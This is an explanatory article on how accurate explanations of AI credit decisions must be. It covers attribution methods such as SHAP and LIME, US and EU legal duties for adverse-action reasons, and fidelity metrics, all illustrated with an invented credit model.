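# Minimum accuracy requirements for explanations of AI decisions

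## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

An explanation of an AI decision is accurate when the reasons it gives are the ones the model's output depended on. Lenders, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to score people, and where a model is too complex to read, a separate method usually supplies the reasons. An applicant can then receive one reason for a refusal when the score depended on another. Researchers call the match between an explanation and the model its fidelity, or faithfulness. A minimum accuracy requirement sets how close that match must be before a firm may rely on the explanation.

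The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged a mismatch of this kind at Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the office's investigation, employees who turned applicants down by hand chose up to three reasons from a fixed drop-down menu. Earnest's models weighed facts about an applicant's education, including the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, but some versions of the menu omitted some of these facts. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced nothing specific, and an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the applicant, without any insight into that model. Earnest denies the allegations and settled for $2.5 million.

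Inaccurate explanations harm the applicant most. In its public statement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the office alleged that inaccurate notices kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three things an explanation can do for the person affected: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change. An explanation that gives a false reason fails at all three. An applicant told that her income was too low may spend a year raising it while her college still counts against her, and she will not think to ask whether a lender is allowed to hold her college against her. That question arose at Earnest because the state alleged that the lender's use of the college default rate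 penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Other lenders may have the same problem without knowing it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, examined car-loan companies whose models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the companies had never validated that their process for selecting reasons gave accurate results.

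### Model, score, cut-off and decision

A model takes facts about a person, called inputs or features, and returns a number, called the score. The firm sets a cut-off, and the decision depends on whether the score falls above or below it. Many explanation methods explain the score, but the applicant cares about the decision. Explaining the score is different from explaining the decision, because a large change in the score may not change the decision.

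A small invented credit model makes the difference easy to see. All its figures are illustrations.

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20D + 0.10M + 0.40DM + 0.05H

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, M is 1 if she has missed payments, and H is 1 if her credit history is short. Otherwise, each is 0. The lender refuses credit when the risk is 0.50 or more. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 0.85, so the lender refuses her.

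The term 0.40DM is an interaction, which adds to the risk only when high debt and missed payments occur together. With a long credit history, debt alone gives a risk of 0.30 and missed payments alone give 0.20, but the two together give 0.80. The interaction's 0.40 belongs to neither input alone, so any method that assigns one number to each input has to divide it somehow, even when the whole formula is known.

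### The forms an explanation can take

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021, NISTIR 8312), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, from models that need a post-hoc explanation. Other software often builds these explanations by querying the model from outside.

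The most common post-hoc product is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games. The idea is to start with every input at a reference value, a value that stands for the input's absence, then switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's real values and record how far the score moves at each switch. With interactions in the model the movement depends on the order of switching, so SHAP averages over all orders. For input i among n inputs:

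φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S ranges over every set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their reference values. For the refused applicant, with reference values of 0, the inputs can be ordered in six ways, and only the order of debt and missed payments relative to each other matters.

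| Order (illustration) | Debt adds | Missed payments add | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before missed payments (3 orders) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Missed payments before debt (3 orders) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average: the Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The averages and the starting risk of 0.10 add up to 0.85. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property and two others. An absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

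Local accuracy constrains only the total of one applicant's attributions, so a single attribution need not equal the effect of removing that input. Subtracting the 0.30 for missed payments from 0.85 gives 0.55, still a refusal, but running the model with M at 0 gives a risk of 0.35, an approval. The results differ because the 0.30 is an average over orders. The attributions also depend on the reference values. Measured against a reference person who also has missed payments, debt receives 0.60 and missed payments receive nothing. Lundberg and Lee's own definition replaces fixed reference values with the model's expected score over a population, which still requires choosing a population.

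Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method makes altered copies of a case by switching off random sets of its inputs, has the model score each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. The weights in that linear model are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f, π defines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The method therefore makes the trade-off between fidelity and brevity explicit. It aims for fidelity near the case, but even that can fail. If the model is strongly non-linear around the case, there may be no short linear explanation that is faithful to it. LIME can also fail when the inputs it switches off can't express what the model relies on. The paper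 gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which can't be explained by the presence or absence of image patches.

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, in this case only for cases similar to one person's. A firm can also fit one surrogate to the complex model's behaviour across all applicants and use it to explain the whole model. Surrogates are often decision trees or rules. For the invented model, the rule "refuse if debt is high and payments were missed" reproduces every decision, because no other combination of inputs scores above 0.35, but it doesn't reproduce any of the scores.

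A counterfactual explanation states what change to the inputs would have changed the decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it at £45,000. Such a statement describes how the outcome depends on outside facts without revealing the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. The refused applicant in the invented model would have got credit with low debt (risk 0.25) or with no missed payments (0.35), whereas a longer history would have left her at 0.80. The first two statements are both correct, but neither shows that she was refused only because she had both high debt and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. A complete explanation can be long, however. *Axiomatic Foundations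 of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist for a given case, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous.

The last type of explanation is the written reasons, the sentences or codes in the decision letter itself. US lenders must give applicants they turn down a short list of the main reasons, known as the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets this duty as requiring the reasons to be faithful to the model. Language models can now write these explanations. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a language model receives the person's profile, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and turns them into a narrative for that person. Errors can then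 arise in the SHAP values, the prose or both.

Principal reasons and counterfactuals both identify a few inputs, and people tend to read them as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that this advice works only under certain assumptions, including that the change in an input corresponds to something a person can do and that the model stays stable over time. For example, an applicant may clear her debt because of a letter that accurately explained her rejection, but be assessed by a new model when she reapplies.

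### Explanation accuracy in NIST's four principles

NIST's report offers widely usable terms for separating these questions. Its first principle, explanation, requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, regardless of their quality. The second, meaningful, requires that the intended audience understand them. The third, explanation accuracy, requires that they correctly reflect why the system produced its output or how it works. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues add the third principle because a system could satisfy the first two with a clear but false explanation.

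"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence", published by NIST in 2021, distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which concerns whether the system's judgement is right. Decision accuracy has standard measures, but according to the paper, researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy at the time.

Their principle also allows short explanations. A neuroscientist can describe a finding to an undergraduate in less detail than to a colleague without saying anything false. The US weather service's tornado warning omits why forecasters issued it, which is appropriate for people who need to take shelter. The allowance makes sense, but it needs a limit, which the principle does not supply. In the invented model, a letter that cites high debt and missed payments but not the short history omits 0.05 of a risk of 0.85, and the decision would be the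 same without that 0.05. A letter that cites high debt and short history is just as short, but it omits the missed payments, without which the lender would have approved the loan.

Having an employee write the reasons may not make them accurate. Phillips and colleagues tested people against the principles they propose for AI and found that people do poorly on the third, explanation accuracy. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for selections they had never made. An employee explaining a model's decision from the outside, as at Earnest, has even less information about how it was made than a person explaining their own choice.

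### Plausibility, intelligibility and correctness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a system whose text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce what people would say, but nothing makes its sentences reflect the model's computation. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with such an explanation and believes the explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to discount it.

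Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish fidelity either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

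An explanation is intelligible if the recipient can follow it. The complete formula of a credit model with a thousand variables has perfect fidelity but is useless to an applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that even linear models, which people tend to regard as readable, have this problem. When hundreds of inputs contribute to a prediction, no user can understand why the model made it, even if every weight is shown.

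An explanation's accuracy is also separate from the model's correctness. The best example is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The resulting classifier relied on the snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were faithful because they showed what the model relied on, even though that was a bad basis for its predictions. A firm that marks down explanations because their reasons look wrong will discard the ones that reveal a faulty model, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg also reject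 scoring explanations against human notions of the right answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect fidelity is unattainable for an explanation simpler than its model, because such an explanation loses information by definition and must diverge from the model for some inputs. Searching for counter-examples will therefore rule out every method. They want graded criteria that can establish when a method is faithful enough to use, perhaps for one task or one region of the inputs and not for another. The invented model has such regions. For an applicant with no missed payments, the interaction has no effect, and the Shapley values, 0.20 for high debt and 0.05 for a short history, are the exact effects of removing each input. For the applicant with all three marks, the Shapley value for missed payments is 0.30, but removing them would cut her risk by 0.50.

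## What law and supervisors require

Neither US credit law nor EU data protection law sets a minimum fidelity score or a maximum share of wrong explanations. US credit law requires accurate reasons for a refusal, and EU law requires an accurate explanation of how a firm used a person's data. Guidance from US bank supervisors mostly concerns whether the model is sound.

### Accurate reasons in US credit law

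The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US federal statute against discrimination in lending, entitles every applicant a lender turns down to a statement of reasons. Under section 1691(d) of the U.S. Code, the statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The same duty applies when a lender revokes credit or changes the terms of an existing loan.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, also requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

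The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone on the basis of a credit score may cite only factors that went into the score, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. A lender that marks applicants down for their college's default rate therefore has to name that rate when it was a principal reason.

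The commentary is less strict about detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough when the applicant had moved too recently. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The notice must list the right factors, but it need not include the sign and size that a feature attribution gives each input.

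The Fair Credit Reporting Act is stricter than ECOA about order. A lender that relies on a credit score from a consumer report must list the key factors that lowered the score in order of importance. The list explains the score, but the lender's decision may also have depended on other things. Under the commentary, the list therefore cannot substitute for the reasons ECOA requires.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model but an employee refuses her, the reasons must be the ones the employee considered. If her score falls in a middle range that the lender sends for review, and the employee refuses her, the reasons must come from both the model and the review. Suppose the lender in the invented model sends every risk between 0.30 and 0.50 to an employee. An applicant with high debt and a short credit history has a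 risk of 0.35, and the employee refuses her because her income is irregular. A letter that cites only debt and credit history would accurately explain the model's result but not the refusal, because it omits her irregular income.

### Two approved methods can give different reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons but does not require a particular one. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, but the commentary does not define that phrase.

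Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard that awards points for each answer. The invented model does not work this way, because of its interaction between debt and missed payments. A lender could adapt the methods by calculating Shapley values against a reference person who represents the comparison group. Suppose nearly all applicants have none of the three problems, so the reference values for that group are all 0, as before. The highest risk that still passes is 0.35, for someone with high debt and a short history, so that person represents the people who only just passed. The refused applicant, who has all three problems, then gets these values:

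| Comparison group (illustration) | High debt | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All applicants | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Her only reason for refusal is missed payments when she is compared with people who only just passed, but her largest reason is high debt when she is compared with all applicants. Both rows are arithmetically correct, but a letter based on the top row would leave out her debt, even though she would have been approved with low debt, at a risk of 0.25. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, yet a comparison modelled on one of its own methods leaves one out here. The commentary therefore doesn't settle which comparison group a lender with a complex model should use, and the lender has to choose one and be able to defend the choice.

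### The withdrawn circulars

Two CFPB circulars had applied these rules to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote described post-hoc explanations as approximations of the model and required lenders to be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which "may not be possible with ...". This came close to requiring a fidelity test, but the circular named no metric, sample size or pass mark.

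Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not pick the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms if that reason is inaccurate, or give a reason so broad that it hides the real one. For example, if a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income.

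The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave three reasons for the whole batch. It wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think firms' reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. The CFPB claimed that many of the documents had gone beyond the statutes, but it raised no specific objection to either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and does not intend to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

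The withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the commentary in force. CFPB circulars impose no legal requirements on firms, according to the 2023 circular. The ban on ticking the nearest reason comes from an appendix to Regulation B, so it still applies. It would cover a drop-down menu like Earnest's if the menu lacked the real reason.

The statement about validating post-hoc explanations has no such backing. A lender can still infer the need for validation, since it can hardly know that its reasons are accurate without checking them. But the commentary regulates the notice, not the process behind it, so a lender complies if its reasons are right, even if it never tested them, and may break the rule by sending a wrong reason despite careful testing.

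State attorneys general and other federal regulators share the CFPB's enforcement authority over many lenders, according to the Federal Register notice. Massachusetts settled with Earnest in the same year as the withdrawal.

### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's page on the regulation, the April rule removed liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm some groups more than others. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Its effective date is 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO.

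The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, opposes the rule, but its article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the provisions that "remain untouched". The article also reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down. The CFPB's other amendment, issued in May, removed denial reasons from the data lenders report on small-business loans. That reporting is separate from the notice a lender sends an applicant.

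The April rule limits what an applicant can do with an accurate reason, though she learns as much from it as before. If a lender tells her that her college's default rate counted against her, she can no longer rely on Regulation B to claim that the practice is unlawful because it penalises Black and Hispanic applicants more often. She would need a state law, a court willing to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, or, for a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act.

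### Bank supervision

Supervisors also examine how banks manage their models. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on the subject with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as letter SR 26-2. It supersedes SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on model risk, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

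The guidance mentions explanations only briefly. It recommends that a bank check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the bank can use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The guidance does not discuss how to check the interpretability measures themselves, so a bank could use SHAP values to judge a credit model sound without testing whether those values match the model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, has rescinded an examination handbook that included a test of whether a model's explainability suited its use. The new guidance contains no equivalent test.

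The guidance calls for more rigorous testing of more material models, and materiality depends on a model's purpose and on how much business relies on it. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. By that reasoning, software that selects the reasons for refusal letters deserves close testing even if it is a small part of the bank's systems, because the law requires the letters. But the guidance doesn't mention such software, and whether it counts as a model may depend on how it works. The definition covers statistical methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, which plausibly includes a program that calculates SHAP values. It excludes deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them, which could exclude the table that converts those values into standard phrases, even though an error in that table would mislead the applicant just as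 badly.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If an inaccurate explanation leads an applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong problem, the bank loses no money unless she sues or a regulator acts. A bank that follows the definition strictly could therefore treat an explanation tool as low-risk even if it misleads thousands of people.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and the other regulators leave banks to choose controls for these systems under their own governance practices. If a bank calculates SHAP values and has a language model turn them into a letter, the guidance may cover the calculation but not the writing. ECOA requires the reasons in the letter to be accurate whichever step produced them.

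Even within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the deposit insurer's letter to the banks it supervises, repeats this. A footnote in the guidance preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank that sends inaccurate refusal letters could therefore still face action for breaking credit law.

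### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

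A Vienna court then appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included, at a minimum, her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information's accuracy. An outsider could recalculate her score from the formula and the values, and the other scores would help show whether the company really used that formula.

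The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) puts more weight on intelligibility. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

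The key words are "actually applied", which also appear in the passage of the judgment that datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes. They mean that an explanation must be faithful to what the system did in her case, so a general account of how credit scoring works fails if the system did something else. In the invented model, for instance, "equal weighting" would be false for the refused applicant, because low debt would cut her risk by 0.60 and a longer credit history by only 0.05. The duty to explain how the firm used the data also seems to go further than the US rule, which only requires the firm to name the factor.

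A firm can check a statement about how different data would change the result by running the model again with that data. It is harder to decide what counts as the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation even though its client makes the final choice. But if the scoring company doesn't know the client's cut-off, it can show how the score would change but not whether the customer would have got the contract.

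Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. The CJEU ruled that a firm making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. A firm that claims a trade secret should therefore expect that the authority or court may compare its formula with the explanation it gave.

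The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the firms using them to interpret the output. The instructions must state how accurate the system's output is, but this requirement does not cover the accuracy of its explanations. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Neither article sets a numerical minimum for the fidelity of explanations. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

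### What the firm has to decide

Some errors matter in law whatever metric a firm uses. Under the US rules, a letter is wrong if it cites a factor the model did not score or leaves out a principal reason. Under the GDPR, an explanation is wrong if it describes a procedure the firm did not apply. A firm can base its definition of a materially unfaithful explanation on these errors, but it must still decide which reasons are principal. In the invented model, the short history is clearly minor, but a model with a thousand inputs will have many borderline factors.

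The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so the firm must also choose its own limit. That limit helps the firm control its process and gives it evidence that it took care, but it does not create a legal allowance for errors. ECOA gives each applicant a right to the specific reasons for her refusal, so an acceptable average does not excuse an inaccurate letter. For example, a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year with a failure rate of 1% sends 500 materially unfaithful explanations. Any of those 500 people could have a complaint, even if the lender's own limit was 2%.

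The CFPB concluded in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular is no longer in effect, but ECOA contains no exception for models that are hard to explain. If a lender cannot give such reasons even with a better explanation method, it may have to replace the credit model with one whose reasons it can check.

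## Testing feature attributions and lists of reasons

A firm can check an explanation with a perturbation test, which means changing the model's inputs and seeing whether the score responds as the explanation implies. The firm only has to run the model on the altered data, so a lender can test a model it bought from a vendor without access to its internals.

### How a perturbation test works

1. Run the model on the applicant's real data and record the score.
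2. Work out what the explanation implies. If it gives high debt 0.40 of the risk, one reading is that the risk would be 0.40 lower without the debt.
3. Replace one or more inputs with their reference values and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the model again and record how far the score fell.
5. Compare that fall with the fall the explanation implied. Repeat for other inputs and other applicants, and combine the results into one number.

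The refused applicant in the invented model has a risk of 0.85 and three inputs, which a tester can remove in seven combinations. The table compares two attributions on these combinations. The first uses Shapley values, which are 0.40 for debt, 0.30 for missed payments and 0.05 for a short history. The second uses feature ablation, which removes each input alone and reports the fall in risk, giving 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05 for the same inputs. The tester predicts the effect of removing several inputs together by adding their attributions.

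| Inputs set to 0 (illustration) | New risk | Actual fall | Fall implied by Shapley values | Fall implied by one-at-a-time values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Missed payments | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Short history | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Debt and short history | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Missed payments and short history | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
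| All three | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.15 |

Neither attribution is accurate in every case. The one-at-a-time values count the interaction's 0.40 twice when debt and missed payments are both removed, so they imply a fall in risk larger than the applicant's total risk. The Shapley values split the interaction in half, so they understate the fall when only one of the two inputs is removed.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so in practice a firm must choose a sample to test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* breaks every metric of this kind into three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

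### The main metrics

Infidelity (Yeh and colleagues, 2019) and faithfulness correlation (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) require numerical attributions. The deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) require a ranking. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) require only a list of reasons.

In the formulas below, s(x) is the applicant's score, φ is the attribution, I is a change to the inputs, and R is the list of reasons. A higher score favours the decision the firm is explaining. "Without R" means the inputs in R are set to their reference values, and "only R" means all the other inputs are. The ranges apply when the score is a probability.

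| Metric | Formula | Range | Better | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]² | 0 upwards | Lower | The attributions predict how far the score moves |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation, over sets of inputs of one size, between the fall in score and the sum of the attributions | −1 to 1 | Higher | Sets with larger attributions matter more |
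| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(without R) | −1 to 1 | Higher | The score depends on the listed reasons |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R) | −1 to 1 | Lower | The listed reasons are enough to produce the score |
| Deletion area | Area under the score as inputs go, top-ranked first | 0 to 1 | Lower | The score collapses once the top-ranked inputs go |
| Insertion area | Area under the score as inputs return, top-ranked first | 0 to 1 | Higher | The score recovers once the top-ranked inputs return |

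### Scoring an attribution

Infidelity is a mean squared error. Over the three single removals in the invented model, the Shapley values are wrong by 0.20, 0.20 and 0, so their infidelity is 0.027. The one-at-a-time values score 0, the best possible result. Over all seven removals, the Shapley values score 0.023 and the one-at-a-time values 0.046. The explanation that scores better therefore depends on which removals the firm tests, even though the applicant, the model and the formula are the same.

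The firm should choose the removals that match how people will use the numbers. If staff tell a customer how much her risk would fall if she cleared her debt, they are relying on a single removal, and the Shapley value would misstate the drop by 0.20. If an analyst wants to divide the whole gap between this applicant and one with no problems, the removal of all three matters most, and the one-at-a-time values are wrong by 0.40.

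A limit on infidelity also has to be achievable. Because of the interaction, no set of three numbers can predict all seven falls exactly. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.014, from attributions of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, so a firm that set its limit at 0.01 would reject every attribution. Minimising the average error also produces a wrong number for the short history, the only feature with an unambiguous effect. The best-scoring attribution gives it 0.10, although removing it lowers the risk by exactly 0.05 whatever else the tester removes.

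The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change in the input, so each attribution must be an amount per unit of input. A Shapley value is the total for the input's whole difference from its reference value. The total and the per-unit amount are the same here because every input is 0 or 1 and every reference value is 0. But if debt were in dollars, with $12,000 for the applicant and a reference value of $2,000, the tester would have to divide a Shapley value of 0.40 by the difference of 10,000 before using the formula.

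Faithfulness correlation is a less strict test. Over single removals, the Shapley values have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual falls, and the one-at-a-time values have 1.00. Over pairs, the correlations are 0.91 and 0.86, so the order reverses here too. But correlation ignores scale. Doubling every Shapley value would leave both correlations unchanged, although the doubled values would account for a fall of 1.50 when the actual fall is 0.75. The metric can support a claim that one input mattered more than another, but not a claim about how much.

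### Scoring a list of reasons

A refusal letter usually contains no numbers, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the natural metrics for it. A letter that lists high debt and missed payments does well on both. Removing those two features lowers the risk from 0.85 to 0.15, a comprehensiveness of 0.70. Keeping only those two leaves the risk at 0.80, a sufficiency of 0.05, where lower is better.

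A list of high debt and short history is bad because it omits the missed payments. Yet its comprehensiveness is 0.65, almost as high as the good list's. Removing the debt also removes its interaction with the missed payments, so the score includes an effect that depended equally on the omitted reason. The omission shows up in sufficiency, because the risk with only these two reasons is 0.35. That gives the list a sufficiency score of 0.50, compared with 0.05 for the good list.

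Comprehensiveness fails in a different way when either of two problems is enough for a refusal. Suppose another lender's model gives a risk of 0.10, plus 0.60 if the applicant has high debt, missed payments or both. For an applicant with both, a letter that cites only the debt has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the debt alone produces the full risk of 0.70. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible result in this model, because the missed payments keep the risk at 0.70 after the debt is removed. The debt was enough for a refusal, but removing it would not have helped the applicant. A firm that reports only one of the two metrics will miss one of these errors.

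Both metrics tend to give better scores to longer lists. Adding the short history to the good list raises comprehensiveness to 0.75 and brings sufficiency to 0, although nobody would call it a main reason for this refusal. Comparisons are therefore fair only between lists of the same length.

A less accurate list can also get a better sufficiency score when some inputs count in the applicant's favour. Suppose a high income lowers the refused applicant's risk by 0.20, to 0.65, and the reference value for high income is 0. Keeping only debt and missed payments then gives a risk of 0.80, so sufficiency is −0.15. Lower is better under the formula, so this list scores better than one that reproduces her risk exactly, which gets 0. PGU, a related metric in *Navigating Disagreement*, avoids the problem by penalising a change in either direction.

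These figures measure the score, but the letter explains the decision. A lender can also run a simpler check of whether the listed reasons alone would still have led to a refusal. Debt and missed payments would have, since they give a score of 0.80 against the cut-off of 0.50, but debt and short history give only 0.35. The check gives a yes or no for each letter, which is easier to count across thousands of letters than an average difference in risk.

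### Scoring a ranking

A deletion curve shows how the applicant's score changes as inputs are removed one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. An insertion curve starts from the reference values and shows how the score changes as the applicant's inputs are put back in the same order. The metric is the area under each curve. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses a deletion metric called selectivity, which it adapts from a test that blanks out image pixels.

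| Ranking (illustration) | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, history | 0.85, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Debt, history, missed payments | 0.85, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.85 | 0.38 |
| History, debt, missed payments | 0.85, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.35, 0.85 | 0.33 |

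Moving missed payments from second place to last barely changes the deletion area, because deleting debt has already removed the interaction, but it lowers the insertion area from 0.53 to 0.38. Neither curve can distinguish the Shapley values from the one-at-a-time values, since both sets rank debt first, missed payments second and history third.

A deletion area also means little on its own. The six possible rankings of this applicant's inputs have deletion areas between 0.29 and 0.53, and a ranking picked at random would average 0.39. The useful result is how far an explanation beats that average, which will differ for another applicant or model.

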